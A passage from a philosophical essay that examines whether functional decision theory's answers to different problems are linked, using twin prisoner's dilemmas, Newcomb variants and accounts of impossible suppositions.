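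The allowance that Yudkowsky and Soares make for a stray cosmic ray doesn't cover this case, because a disturbed calculator is still computing the same sum. The twins are more like two working calculators, one computing 6288 + 1048 and the other 6288 + 1049. The second correctly displays 7337, but the principle about copies doesn't determine what it would display if the first sum came to 3159.

Sylvester Kollin raises a similar difficulty by a different argument in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* (2022). No real agent can compute everything that an ideal decision theory requires, so she takes shortcuts, such as estimating expected utilities from random samples. Two agents will take different shortcuts, so strictly they will compute different functions. Kollin draws a graph with arrows from the ideal theory to each agent's approximation. Changing the output of one approximation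 affects neither the ideal theory nor the other agent's approximation, so both agents defect. *Cheating Death in Damascus* requires only that the other prisoner run "a close approximation of" the agent's algorithm, and Kollin finds no explanation there of why that would be enough.

Fiona may be unable to rule out that she and the other prisoner compute exactly the same thing. If *s* is her probability that they do, then by cooperating she gains $999,000 with probability *s* and otherwise loses $1,000, so she should cooperate if *s* is more than one in a thousand. Kollin rejects this reply because there are so many ways to approximate a theory that an exact match is too unlikely. He gives no estimate, but one in a thousand does seem high when even the smallest difference prevents a match.

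Kollin treats the whole table of problems and acts as a single variable. Two agents then have different variables if their tables differ anywhere, even on a problem that neither will ever face. He considers splitting the table into parts, so that two agents who differ on hard problems can still share the part that covers an easy one. The finest split gives each situation its own part, as in equation (4). He thinks splitting is also fragile, since both agents must split the table in exactly the same way, and neither may have access to a complete list of situations. Smaller parts also make it easier for agents with slightly different functions to cooperate, but harder for agents with slightly different inputs, because those inputs are less likely to fall in the same part.

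In a comment on the post, a reader objects that Kollin takes the rules for such variables too seriously. The reader considers the variables practical devices for modelling what happens when an agent decides, and thinks different agents may reasonably draw them differently. This would let Fiona cooperate with her twin by using one variable for both of them. But she also needs a standard by which the arrow that led her to pick up $1 instead of $100 is a mistake, and it is hard to see how convenience alone could provide one.

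Kollin himself would use ordinary conditional probabilities. An agent would ask how likely the other is to cooperate *given* that her own procedure outputs "cooperate", and a strong resemblance between them could then be enough for her to cooperate. *Entangled Equilibria and the Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* likewise models players who cooperate because they believe the other is similar to them, without either predicting the other. But conditional probabilities pick up every correlation, including some that FDT agents are supposed to ignore. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) makes this point with the smoking lesion. If an agent's procedure outputs "smoke", that is evidence that she has the lesion, so she refrains, just as an EDT agent does. Kollin doesn't find the smoking lesion a persuasive objection to EDT, but Yudkowsky and Soares want her to smoke.

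### How similar is similar enough?

William MacAskill raised several of these worries in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, though he asked about similar algorithms rather than similar inputs. He begins with predictors who hardly model the agent. One predictor might only ask where you are from, because Scots tend to take one box and the English two. Another might paint the transparent box your favourite colour and expect that you won't be able to resist it. Both can do better than chance without running anything like your decision function, so an FDT agent should take both boxes. MacAskill considers also counting "sufficiently similar" algorithms, but replies that these predictors aren't running a similar algorithm either. He thinks FDT therefore recommends two-boxing in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it.

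Several commenters readily accepted that. They said two-boxing is correct if the predictor looks only at nationality, and Levinstein and Soares say the same about a predictor who looks only at eye colour. Abram Demski, who had commented on MacAskill's draft, doubts that one-boxing is clearly right when the prediction method is so weak, but he suggests that the connection might be partial. Suppose you are Scottish and take two boxes because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. He thinks that if you had taken one box, those 10% might well have done so too, although this may not be enough to change the prediction.

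Demski's suggestion bears on Schwarz's question. The 10% have different beliefs and memories from yours, and hence different inputs. If their answers would still change with yours, strict separation is false, and the answers must be linked by something other than a shared input. In Demski's example, the link is a shared reason for choosing. It seems sensible to link two people facing the same problem this way, but people can also act on the same reason in very different problems. Fiona picks up $100 because she prefers a larger sum, and that preference might also tempt her to take both boxes.

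MacAskill next argues that FDT implausibly lets a tiny physical change flip an agent's choice. Suppose a physical process S, like the lesion, affects both whether people take one box and whether that box contains money. An FDT agent takes both boxes. But if S changes in tiny steps until it amounts to a predictor who reasons about the agent, she takes one box at the end of the series, so one of those steps must have flipped her choice.

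Demski and others replied that every theory of expected utility has such switching points. One of them, a MIRI employee who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, compares the agent to someone choosing between two hotels. If the price of one creeps upwards, the customer will at some point switch to the other. But at that point the two hotels are almost equally good, so the customer loses next to nothing by choosing wrongly. The agent in MacAskill's series is in a different position if dependence is all or nothing. With a 99% accurate predictor, two-boxing is better by $1,000 just before the jump and one-boxing is better by $979,000 just after it, so a change too small to notice shifts the difference between them by $980,000. The hotel comparison works only if dependence comes in degrees, which it doesn't on the strict separate-answers reading, because two inputs are either identical or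 they aren't.

*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* has a version of this argument without the gradual series. One predictor checks for a gene that is 99.9% correlated with two-boxing. Another runs a simulation of the agent that is also 99.9% accurate and errs in exactly the same cases, so the two always make the same forecast. An FDT agent takes both boxes with the first predictor and one box with the second. The essay argues that the choice of method shouldn't matter if the two always agree, and adds a case in which both predictors send signals and the boxes are filled according to whichever arrives first. A defender can answer that the methods agree in fact but would have given different forecasts had the function's output been different, much as two calculators can both happen to be pink. The defender still needs to explain how different the output, or the input, must be before the forecasts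 differ.

The last of these arguments in MacAskill's critique is that there are no facts for such an explanation to appeal to. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours except that it puts a minus sign in front of results where ours has none, and omits it where ours has one. The two calculators run different algorithms if foreigners use the minus sign as we do, but the same algorithm if foreigners use it to mark positive numbers. MacAskill argues that there are really only two physical processes, and that whether they compute the same function depends on how we choose to interpret their outputs. With enough freedom of interpretation, some part of the American economy might count as running FDT, and an agent who supposed a different output would also have to suppose a different economy.

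One commenter replied that the two calculators are plainly isomorphic, meaning that every step of one translates into a step of the other, and that this is enough. On this view, if a simulation of you outputs "une boîte" when you output "one box", you should treat the two as a single choice, and you can ignore differences in speed or power consumption unless the problem depends on them. Demski conceded more, calling the indeterminacy a big challenge for FDT and agreeing that a successful account shouldn't connect an agent's choice with the economy. But he thinks other questions, such as whether an organism is suffering, also require facts about which computations are running. He also suggests that an agent's view of what depends on what may be subjective, as her probabilities are.

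The appeal to translation helps with twins, because their two models match once we replace "Fiona" and "her twin" with "I" and "the other prisoner". But it doesn't settle which differences matter to the problem. Somebody still has to declare that a difference such as the view from a window is irrelevant.

### Can similar problems share an answer?

A defender of the separate-answers reading might therefore treat some inputs as the same problem. The grouping must put Fiona and her twin together in the prisoner's dilemma, but keep the choice between the two bills separate from Newcomb's problem. It can't depend on whether the answers agree, because the agent is still working them out. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* gives the example of a twin who has been psychologically identical to you until now and who defects. If you defect too, you were both running the same algorithm, so you should have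 cooperated. If you cooperate, you were running different algorithms, so you should have defected.

Closeness is the obvious candidate. Suppose that two versions of Newcomb's problem count as close if their predictors' accuracies differ by no more than a hundredth of a percentage point, and that answers to close problems always move together. Then a series of close versions, running from a predictor who is right 99% of the time to one who is right half the time, ties all their answers together. But FDT's answers to these problems shouldn't all be the same. With the usual sums in the boxes, one-boxing is better only if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Somewhere in the series, two neighbouring versions therefore have different correct answers, and an agent who answers them alike gets one wrong. If she instead draws a boundary there, or anywhere else, the sharp jumps return.

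Dependence could instead fade as problems become less alike. Then an agent wouldn't need a boundary, and a long chain of small steps wouldn't connect its two ends strongly. Fiona cooperates with her twin if she gives more than a one in a thousand chance to their answers moving together. In the choice between the bills, where the other problem is Newcomb's, a connection of slightly more than one in 10,000 is enough to make her give up $99. Dependence could be above the first figure for the twins and below the second for the bills and Newcomb's problem, but the second figure shrinks as the prize grows. If the predictor put $1 billion in the opaque box for one-boxers instead of $1 million, a connection of about one in ten million would be enough. However weak the connection, a large enough prize in the other problem will outweigh the bills, so dependence between problems of different kinds has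 to fall to zero.

A better proposal is to give the function a summary of the problem as its input. Before deciding, the agent removes details that have no causal bearing on anyone's payoffs, such as the view from the window, and replaces names with "I" and "the other prisoner". She and her twin then have exactly the same input, so they can cooperate even on the strict separate-answers reading. The choice between two bills still differs from Newcomb's problem, which involves a predictor, so Fiona takes the $100. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this in practice when they apply their equations to the simplest model that fits a dilemma. However, they present these models as idealisations and say that a real agent's model would contain a variable for each of her beliefs.

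The summary can't remove every small difference. If one twin stands to win a cent more than the other, the summary has to include that cent because it affects the payoffs, so the twins' inputs differ again. Rounding the sums would remove the cent, but amounts on either side of a rounding boundary would still count as different. Kollin's worry about splitting the table applies here too, because two agents may summarise in slightly different ways.

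The gym case is harder still. If Fiona needs three dozen sessions to get fit, how often she has already gone affects what today's session will achieve. An accurate summary must therefore include her attendance, which makes each session a separate problem. Holding her other answers fixed, she will gain by skipping today unless this visit makes the difference between getting fit and not. For her to go anyway, the summary would have to leave out how often she has been. But if a summary may leave out things that affect the payoffs, it might also reduce both the bills and Newcomb's problem to "take the larger amount or leave it", and Fiona would again pick up the $1.

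## What follows if its answers to different problems change together?

A defender of functional decision theory could accept that its answers to different problems change together. The gym case already seems to need such a link between different inputs, since Fiona goes today because she expects her later answers to match. The choice between the two bills showed how badly this reading can work when the problems have almost nothing in common, but a link is more tempting when they look alike.

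### A coin toss today, a predictor tomorrow

The following case is invented and is not Schwarz's. Today Fiona faces two boxes. Box A holds $1,000. A fair coin toss decided whether box B holds $1,000,000 or nothing, and nobody has tried to predict her choice. She may take both boxes or only box B. Tomorrow she faces the standard Newcomb problem, in which one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

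Tomorrow's predictor made her forecast last week. Fiona will forget today's events overnight, so today's choice can't start a habit or change tomorrow's input. She wants as much money as possible over the two days.

Today's problem would be trivial on its own. Box B is worth $500,000 on average whether or not she takes box A, so we can leave that sum out, and the only thing at stake is the extra $1,000. Over both days, the possible pairs of answers are worth:

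| Today | Tomorrow | Expected total, without today's box B |
|---|---|---|
| Both boxes | One box | $991,000 |
| One box | One box | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $12,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | $11,000 |

If Fiona supposes that her function outputs "one box" today, she expects it to output "one box" tomorrow as well, for a total of $990,000. Let *r* be the chance that, if it output "both boxes" today, it would also output "both boxes" tomorrow. Taking both today is then worth

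$$\$1{,}000+(1-r)\cdot\$990{,}000+r\cdot\$11{,}000=\$991{,}000-\$979{,}000\,r$$

This falls below $990,000 once *r* exceeds 1,000/979,000, or about 0.1%. If *r* is 1%, taking both boxes is worth $981,210, so Fiona leaves the $1,000 in box A.

She gains nothing by giving up the $1,000 today. Tomorrow, one-boxing will be better by $979,000, and a change in today's answer could offset at most $1,000 of that, so her function will output "one box" tomorrow whatever it outputs today.

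It is hard to be sure that *r* is below one in a thousand, because *r* depends on why Fiona's function would have output "both boxes" today. The reason might be that nobody had predicted her choice, which is no reason to take both boxes tomorrow. But it might instead be that the contents of box B were already settled and box A held a free $1,000. That reasoning applies just as well tomorrow, so *r* is above one in a thousand if Fiona gives this second explanation even slightly more than one chance in a thousand.

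### Two answers that support themselves

So far *r* has been a fixed number, but it may depend on FDT's actual answer to today's problem. Fiona considers two suppositions about her function, and one of them is true. On the usual view, supposing something true changes nothing. For example, if it is raining, then whatever would be true if it were raining is already true.

If Fiona's function in fact outputs "one box" today, then "both boxes" is the impossible supposition, and making it may change tomorrow's answer. If her function in fact outputs "both boxes" today, it still outputs "one box" tomorrow, for the reason just given. Supposing "both boxes" today is then supposing the truth, so tomorrow's answer stays "one box" and Fiona can count on the full $991,000.

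| FDT's actual answer today | Value of supposing "one box" | Value of supposing "both boxes" | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "One box" | $990,000 | $991,000 − $979,000*r* | "One box", if *r* is above about 0.1% |
| "Both boxes" | At most $990,000 | $991,000 | "Both boxes" |

Each answer is the best one, given the suppositions that hold when it is the actual answer. In this sense both are self-consistent.

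Newcomb's problem doesn't have this feature. Even if Fiona's function output "both boxes" there, supposing that it output "one box" would raise the chance of a full box to 99%, so "both boxes" would not be the best answer. Causal decision theory (CDT) has the opposite problem in Death in Damascus, a case Yudkowsky and Soares discuss. Death has perfectly predicted which city an agent will be in tomorrow and will be waiting there. She can stay in Damascus or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo. Whichever choice a CDT agent expects to make, she would rather make the other, whereas each of Fiona's choices still looks best once she expects to make it.

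This isn't a contradiction. The equation *x*² = *x* holds for both 0 and 1, which shows only that the equation alone doesn't determine *x*. Nor does Fiona's function give two outputs for one input, because her graph is part of the input. Equation (4) yields "one box" if her graph has an arrow from today's output to tomorrow's, and "both boxes" if it doesn't. Each graph can be accurate about the output it leads to, so FDT's requirement that her graph be accurate doesn't settle which one she should have.

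Fiona can't settle it by deliberating either, because while she deliberates she doesn't know which answer is the actual one. Let *t* be her probability that her function actually outputs "one box" today. Suppose that, if it does, there is a 1% chance that "both boxes" today would bring "both boxes" tomorrow. If it doesn't, "both boxes" is its actual answer and brings no such risk. Her overall *r* is then *t* × 1%. Assume also that supposing "one box" today never changes tomorrow's answer. She then leaves the $1,000 if *t* is above roughly 10% and takes it if *t* is below that. So she leaves the money if she begins 20% confident that she will and takes it if she begins 5% confident, and in either case she can look back and find that her graph was right.

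Yudkowsky and Soares treat much the same pattern as a serious fault in EDT. In their cosmic ray problem, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose Eve, their EDT agent, believes that she almost always takes the $1. She would then see taking the $100 as a sign that a ray had hit her, leaving her $900 down. So she takes the $1, and her belief about herself is correct. If she had believed that she almost always took the $100, she would have taken the $100, and that belief would have been correct too. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that Eve's choices are "at the mercy of her priors" in a way that Fiona's are not. Fiona takes the $100 because no subjunctive dependence connects her choice with the ray. But on the linked-answers reading, whether Fiona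 takes today's $1,000 depends on her prior opinion of herself.

A defender could add a tie-breaker. Where several answers are self-consistent, Fiona should give the one that is worth most when it is the actual answer. "Both boxes" is worth $991,000 and "one box" $990,000, so she would take the money. That seems sensible, but equation (4) contains no such step. It also resembles the ratification procedures that some philosophers have added to EDT and CDT, in which an agent checks whether an act still looks best on the assumption that she has decided on it. Yudkowsky and Soares count it among the advantages of their theory that it needs nothing of the kind. (An agent who could choose today's and tomorrow's answers together, as a policy, would just pick the top row of the earlier table.)

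### Do linked answers break the "all and only" rule?

Fiona is supposed to change all and only the things that subjunctively depend on the output she is considering. A critic might object that tomorrow's answer isn't one of them, but a defender of the link can reply that it is, with some support from *Functional Decision Theory*.

Fiona computes the same function today and tomorrow, but on different inputs. Yudkowsky and Soares write that when Fiona considers refusing to pay a blackmailer, she should imagine a world in which FDT is "the kind of decision theory that refuses". That description presumably covers more than one of FDT's answers. They also compare her supposition to supposing that Fermat's last theorem is false, and say we should then expect elliptic curves to have different properties. (Andrew Wiles proved the theorem using a result about those curves.) So they accept that supposing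 one mathematical falsehood can require changes to other mathematical facts, and FDT's answers to other problems are mathematical facts too.

None of this shows that today's answer and tomorrow's are linked in the way the example needs. It isn't enough that the same rule produces both. A graph would show this as an arrow from the rule to each answer, and Pearl's *do* operator only carries changes forwards along arrows. If Fiona sets today's answer to "both boxes", neither the rule nor tomorrow's answer changes. She likewise ignores the correlation between smoking and cancer when she decides to smoke, because the lesion causes both.

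To get the link, she needs an arrow directly from today's answer to tomorrow's. Neither answer is derived from the other, so it is hard to see why the arrow should point that way and not the reverse. Drawing both arrows would create a loop, which graphs of this sort don't normally allow. She could instead set the rule itself, as she sets the sum rather than a single display when she thinks about two calculators. But then she would be evaluating a change to the rule, whereas equation (4) evaluates a change to one output.

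So what the rule implies again depends on the graph, and nobody has shown that a correct graph must leave out the arrow. The self-consistent answers cause a different difficulty. When Fiona supposes that FDT's answer today is "both boxes", tomorrow's answer may change if the actual answer today is "one box", but nothing changes if it is already "both boxes". What she must alter therefore depends on the answer she is trying to find, so she can't simply work through the rule and then read off the answer.

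### Could a defender accept the result?

A bolder defender might say that Fiona is right to leave the $1,000, because her answers are connected, tomorrow's answer matters far more, and a sensible agent considers everything that varies with her choice. The other two theories also let an agent give up something in one problem for the sake of another, so counting payoffs from other problems can't be irrational in itself.

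That last point is correct. A CDT agent will give up money now to influence what happens later. Suppose tomorrow's predictor hasn't made her forecast yet and is watching today's choice. Carl, the CDT agent, will leave today's $1,000 if doing so raises the chance of a full box tomorrow by more than 0.1 percentage points. Causal theorists also let an agent consider her own later choices when deciding what to do now. Bermúdez, in his introduction to *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality* (2018), describes "sophisticated" choosers, who foresee that they will give in to temptation and take precautions, such as handing their car keys to a friend or agreeing to forfeit money if they miss a workout. Pettigrew, reviewing the same collection, gives an example from Johanna Thoma. You would like to watch one episode of a programme in your coffee break, but you know that after one you will want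 another, and you would rather watch none than two. A sophisticated chooser watches none, because she foresees that after the first episode she would choose to watch the second.

In all these cases, though, the present act causally affects the later outcome. In the two-day example it doesn't, because the forecast has already been made and Fiona will forget what she did. Carl takes today's $1,000. He treats tomorrow's choice as something to predict, and he predicts the same thing whatever he does now.

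EDT is a closer parallel, because an EDT agent's present choice only has to be evidence about her later choices and doesn't have to influence them. Eve leaves today's $1,000 if learning that she had taken it would raise her probability of two-boxing tomorrow by more than about 0.1 percentage points. This threshold is almost the same as Fiona's, but it applies to the difference between two ordinary conditional probabilities instead of to *r*.

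Some philosophers welcome advice of this kind. In the collection Pettigrew summarises, Arif Ahmed imagines that you have just finished the first episode and will face the same temptation in every coffee break of your working life. You would prefer to watch a second episode today but resist on all the later days. Ahmed doubts that resisting today would cause you to resist later, but he thinks it would be evidence that you will. EDT may therefore tell you to stop watching where CDT tells you to carry on. Pettigrew notes that you can treat this as an argument for EDT if you are already sure that resisting is rational, or as an argument for resisting if you already accept EDT.

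People seem to act for the sake of such evidence. Prelec and Bodner (2003), in *Self-signaling and self-control*, call an act self-signalling if someone performs it to get good news about her disposition or prospects, even though it has no effect on them. In a 1984 experiment they describe, George Quattrone and Amos Tversky asked people to keep a hand in cold water for as long as they could bear it. The experimenters then told half of them that a bad heart increases tolerance of cold after exercise, and told the other half that it decreases tolerance. After about a minute on a treadmill, the participants repeated the test, and the vast majority showed a change in tolerance in the direction they had been told indicated a healthy heart. Most were unaware of having tried to influence the result.

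Prelec and Bodner also model a man called Harry, who faces a sexual temptation and takes his decision as a sign of how often he will give in to others like it. He believes that resisting won't weaken his appetite, but he would still like to learn that he seldom gives in. His reasoning is much closer to Fiona's than the example of Carl's car keys is. The experiment shows only that people reason this way. It doesn't show that they are right to, since holding your hand in icy water doesn't treat heart disease.

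The parallel with EDT also fails in an important way. Eve's probabilities concern people who really do take today's $1,000, so she could check records to see how many of them took both boxes the next day. If she finds that they one-box as often as everyone else, she can take the money. In the cosmic ray problem, too, her fear is justified in the sense that she really does end up in hospital on the rare occasions when she takes the $100. Fiona can't check *r* against records, just as she couldn't check her arrow in the case of the two bills. If she leaves the money, so does every FDT agent with her input, so there are no records of what such agents do after taking it.

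Self-knowledge also affects them differently. If Eve has worked out that she will take one box tomorrow, and would still be sure of it after learning that she had taken both today, she takes today's $1,000. In Prelec and Bodner's model, agents also discount good news if they acted in order to receive it. Someone who would give 25 cents to charity just to feel generous learns little about her generosity by giving it. Likewise, Eve should learn little about tomorrow if she leaves the $1,000 only to reassure herself. Fiona can be certain that she will take one box tomorrow and still leave the $1,000, because she worries about what her function would have done under a supposition she may already believe is false.

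A defender may get more help from a gap in CDT's own account of supposition. *Why would you do that?*, a 2019 post on Schwarz's blog, is about the motives an agent would have had if she had chosen differently. Suppose someone stays away from a cliff edge because she is afraid of heights. If going to the edge would have meant that she was unafraid, going may look better than staying away, and CDT will wrongly advise her to go. Similarly, Professor Procrastinate declines to write a review because he knows he would never finish it. If accepting would have meant that he had a stronger sense of duty, he would have finished, and CDT will wrongly advise him to accept. This is very like a cross-problem payoff, since a later success that he can't bring about counts in favour of accepting now.

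If we instead hold the motives fixed, the person at the cliff edge must have got there through some glitch in her brain, and would presumably turn round at once and look for a doctor. Schwarz thinks this is the wrong situation to consider too. He also points out that if motives always shifted to fit the act, an agent would have maximised expected utility whatever she chose. Fiona's two self-consistent answers are a smaller version of the same problem. A commenter called Dmitri proposes that when we suppose an act, we also presuppose certain things, such as that the agent's beliefs and desires don't suddenly change. Schwarz remains uneasy, because someone who walks to the edge for no reason should still notice that she is doing something bizarre.

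These doubts are compatible with Schwarz's later claim that CDT, unlike FDT, has fully precise formulations, since a theory can have several without anyone knowing which is right. But they mean that FDT isn't the only theory that leaves open what else to change. CDT also has trouble with sequences of choices. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, another post on the same blog, discusses two of Ahmed's puzzles in which CDT appears to violate attractive principles about such sequences.

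In the two-day example, however, CDT's gap doesn't affect Carl's choice. Suppose that if Carl left today's $1,000, he would have had different motives and would take one box tomorrow. The forecast would still be what it was last week, so he would lose $1,000 today and another $1,000 tomorrow. He therefore takes both boxes today whether or not his motives stay fixed. Fiona's choice does depend on the link between her answers, because she lets the forecast change along with tomorrow's answer.

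Defenders who accept the result would also lose some of their best arguments. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair dilemma in which FDT loses to a rival. Today's problem looks as fair as any, since its payoffs depend only on the coin and on which boxes the agent takes, and Carl leaves it $1,000 better off than Fiona. She could reply that she is playing for the two-day total, which is far higher for her than for him, but an agent who takes both boxes today and one tomorrow does better still. And if defenders appeal to EDT to justify her choice, they can hardly go on criticising Eve for what David Lewis called managing the news, especially since Eve, unlike Fiona, gives up her money for news that she could check.

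## Can an account of impossible suppositions decide which answers change?

Yudkowsky and Soares don't give Fiona a rule for drawing her graph, but there are several general accounts of how to reason from an impossible supposition. One of them might settle whether her twin's answer to Newcomb's problem would change with her choice of bill.

### When everything follows

To prove that there is no largest prime number, a mathematician supposes that there is one and derives a contradiction. Schwarz points out that in such arguments mathematicians accept "if A were true, B would be true" whenever they can derive B from A, even if B is absurd. In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion). If FDT agents make their suppositions in this way, Schwarz writes, "FDT is doomed". The impossible supposition that FDT outputs "two boxes" for Newcomb's problem would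 imply that the opaque box is empty, that it contains a million dollars, and that it contains a round square.

The same goes for FDT's answers to other problems. If Fiona supposes a false answer to P, she can derive both that the answer to P′ stays the same and that it changes. So explosion supports neither the separate-answers reading nor the linked-answers reading. She can't even calculate an expected utility, because every payoff follows from the false supposition.

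She could avoid this by stopping her reasoning before it reaches the contradiction, as *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* recommends. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have something similar in mind when they compare an agent's hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper, which may leave out most of the world. But if her notes on taking the $100 include a line about her twin, she has to decide what to write there.

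### Probabilities under an impossible supposition

Schwarz's other worry is that Fiona's supposition violates the laws of probability. She is presumably certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, and together with the definition of her function they entail that it outputs "one box" for Newcomb's problem. When she supposes that it outputs "two boxes", she still gives the axioms a probability of 1 but gives 0 to the output they entail, although whatever follows from a certainty must itself be certain. She can hardly give up the axioms, because she needs them to add up her payoffs.

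This threatens one of Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments for the theory. A *representation theorem* shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions will act as if she were maximising expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares say they can adopt such a theorem from James Joyce, because Joyce leaves open how an agent should think about what would happen if she acted differently. Schwarz replies that FDT violates the first two conditions in Joyce's statement of the theorem, because of the incoherent probabilities and because an agent may not perform an act even on the supposition that FDT recommends it. If FDT recommends refusing to pay blackmailers, for example, the blackmailer will probably never make the threat, so the agent will have nothing to refuse.

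Kocurek answers the first trouble by distinguishing the words an agent uses in her own reasoning from the words a theorist uses to describe her. If she supposes "A and not A", the theorist can treat her "not" as meaning something other than ordinary negation. The laws of probability apply to the theorist's "not", and in those terms her probabilities can be coherent. On this view, someone who makes an impossible supposition is trying out a different interpretation of her words. The second trouble remains, because it has nothing to do with impossibility.

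Kocurek's proposal also leaves the answer to P′ open. Fiona could reinterpret "FDT" as naming a function that differs from hers only on the choice between the bills, or one that differs on many problems. Both interpretations have coherent probabilities. Kocurek says people consider only reasonable reinterpretations and that context determines which ones are reasonable, so he doesn't claim to have a complete theory.

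Both philosophers suggest that FDT could do without impossible suppositions. Schwarz asks why an agent shouldn't suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem, which is possible even if false. Kocurek observes that most people don't know which function describes their decision-making. If "my decision algorithm" means whichever algorithm I turn out to have, its output is contingent. He thinks only unusual agents need the impossible version, such as an artificial agent with access to its own source code, or a decision theorist who is certain she would follow FDT whatever it recommended. *Decisions with Non-Logical Counterfactuals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also proposes replacing impossible suppositions. Its author grants that an agent must still identify where her function is being computed, but adds that FDT agents already had that problem.

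Possible suppositions avoid the explosion and the incoherence but still leave the question about P and P′, which Schwarz raised as part of a worry about general suppositions, possible or not. Some people who would take the $100 would also take one box in Newcomb's problem, and others would take both boxes. If Fiona supposes that she is someone who takes the $100, she still has to decide which of these people she would be.

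### Reasoning about open conjectures

Yudkowsky and Soares think the difficulty is technical, because mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false. A mathematician who assumes that the conjecture is false keeps all the theorems she already knows and adds whatever she can derive from them and the new assumption. If Fiona did the same, she would hold her twin's answer fixed only if she had already worked out that FDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Which answers change would then depend on the order in which she did her calculations.

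The method is also reliable only while the conjecture is open. Once somebody has proved it, anyone who assumes the opposite can quickly derive a contradiction. Fiona may avoid this problem because she doesn't know her output while she deliberates, but someone who already knows what FDT outputs for the bills can't use the method to check her reasoning.

A commenter on *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* offers a mathematical example that looks closer to what FDT needs. A number that passes many rounds of a probabilistic test for primes is almost certainly prime, because a non-prime number would very probably have failed one of them. If the number is prime, that reason involves an impossible supposition, but it is still a good reason. However, a theorem gives the chance that any non-prime number would pass, and there is no similar theorem about all the functions that would take the $100.

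In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill doubts that the suppositions make sense even in the case of the two calculators. He argues that the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 would have laws of nature radically unlike ours, because ours depend on mathematics. Either mathematics as a whole would be different there, and nobody could say what FDT would output for P′, or a contradiction would be easy to prove, so every mathematical statement would be true and FDT would output everything.

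Demski replied that causal decision theory (CDT) faces the same problem, because physics is mathematical and so supposing a different event means supposing different mathematics. Another reader objected that one can describe a physical system mathematically and still ask what would happen if its state suddenly changed, and Demski withdrew the argument. A better reply to MacAskill might be that Fiona doesn't need to work out a whole world, only what would happen to a few things she cares about, such as a forecast and her twin's choice. That makes her task smaller, but she still has to work out what her twin would choose.

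### Arrows that stand for explanations

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to define an operator, `true`, that would take any mathematical sentence and revise an agent's probabilities to fit the supposition that the sentence is true. The agent could then ask, for instance, how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They didn't know how to define it, so they gave the agent a graph instead. A graph drawn by hand gives a definite answer to Schwarz's question only because whoever drew it had already decided the answer.

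Some philosophers have proposed a principle for drawing such graphs. Kocurek mentions "grounding" accounts, which extend causal graphs to facts that could not have been otherwise and draw an arrow from one fact to another if the first helps to explain the second. In FDT, supposing a different answer to P would then change the answer to P′ only if the answer to P helps to explain the answer to P′. One can work out the answer to Newcomb's problem without knowing which bill Fiona takes, so the graph has no arrow from the bills to Newcomb's problem, and Fiona takes the $100.

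In other cases there should be an arrow from one answer to another. Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem is also an FDT agent, and that somebody pays her for accurate forecasts. She has her own decision problem, which is what to forecast, and her input is quite unlike Fiona's. She works out Fiona's choice to make her forecast, so her answer depends on Fiona's. If Fiona held fixed the answers to all problems except her own, she would hold the forecast fixed and take both boxes. Defenders of FDT can't want that, so they should reject the strictest form of the separate-answers reading and let an answer change when it is worked out from the one Fiona is supposing. The million dollars is then a cross-problem payoff, but counting it is no stranger than one-boxing in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem.

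This is an attractive test, and it explains why the link between the bills and Newcomb's problem seemed absurd. But it has trouble with twins whose inputs differ slightly. Fiona's answer doesn't explain her twin's any more than her twin's explains hers. If each of them works out the other's choice while making her own, each answer partly explains the other, and the arrows form a loop, which Pearl's graphs don't allow.

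Kocurek doubts that one kind of graph suits every case. He suggests that artificial agents might use machine learning to find out which graphs yield the most utility in a range of typical situations. An agent with an arrow from the bills to Newcomb's problem ends up $99 poorer on average than one without it, so such training would tend to remove the arrow. Fiona can't discover the mistake herself, but a trainer who compares agents with different graphs can. The result would depend on which situations the trainer chose. If none of them resembled the choice between the bills, the training would provide no reason to remove the arrow. Training would also select graphs for the utility they yield, so the resulting graph might not accurately show what depends on what.

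### Conditioning on unproved answers

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares mention another hope, that an agent might learn her function's output by conditioning on the statement that it outputs *a*, as she would on any other evidence. She would need to assign mathematical statements probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, which ordinary probability theory doesn't allow.

Logical induction, a method that researchers at MIRI published in 2016, supplies such probabilities. They behave like prices in a betting market on mathematical statements. The prices change as proofs come in, and no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Demski regards this as significant progress, because the probabilities keep many virtues of ordinary ones without requiring an agent to be certain of everything that her knowledge entails. He therefore thinks Schwarz's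 worry about incoherence has a substantial reply. But he says that so far the method has yielded only a "logically uncertain evidential conditional". This conditional is closer in spirit to evidential decision theory (EDT), and agrees with FDT in some problems but not in general.

The method settles what Fiona should think about her twin. She asks how likely her twin is to take both boxes, given that the function outputs "take the $100" for the bills. Before doing any arithmetic, she may well think that a function that takes the larger bill is slightly more likely to take both boxes, and a difference of about one in 10,000 is enough to make her take the $1. But if she first works out that FDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem, which needs only two lines of arithmetic, the conditional probability will hardly change and she will take the $100. A Fiona with an arrow in her graph can't protect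 herself this way. In the two-day example, she was certain that she would take one box tomorrow and still left today's $1,000.

This protection helps only if the other problem is easy enough to solve beforehand. And if Fiona solves the problem of the bills first, one of her two suppositions will have probability zero, so she can't condition on it. Yudkowsky and Soares note that nobody had a formal definition of conditional probabilities for false logical sentences.

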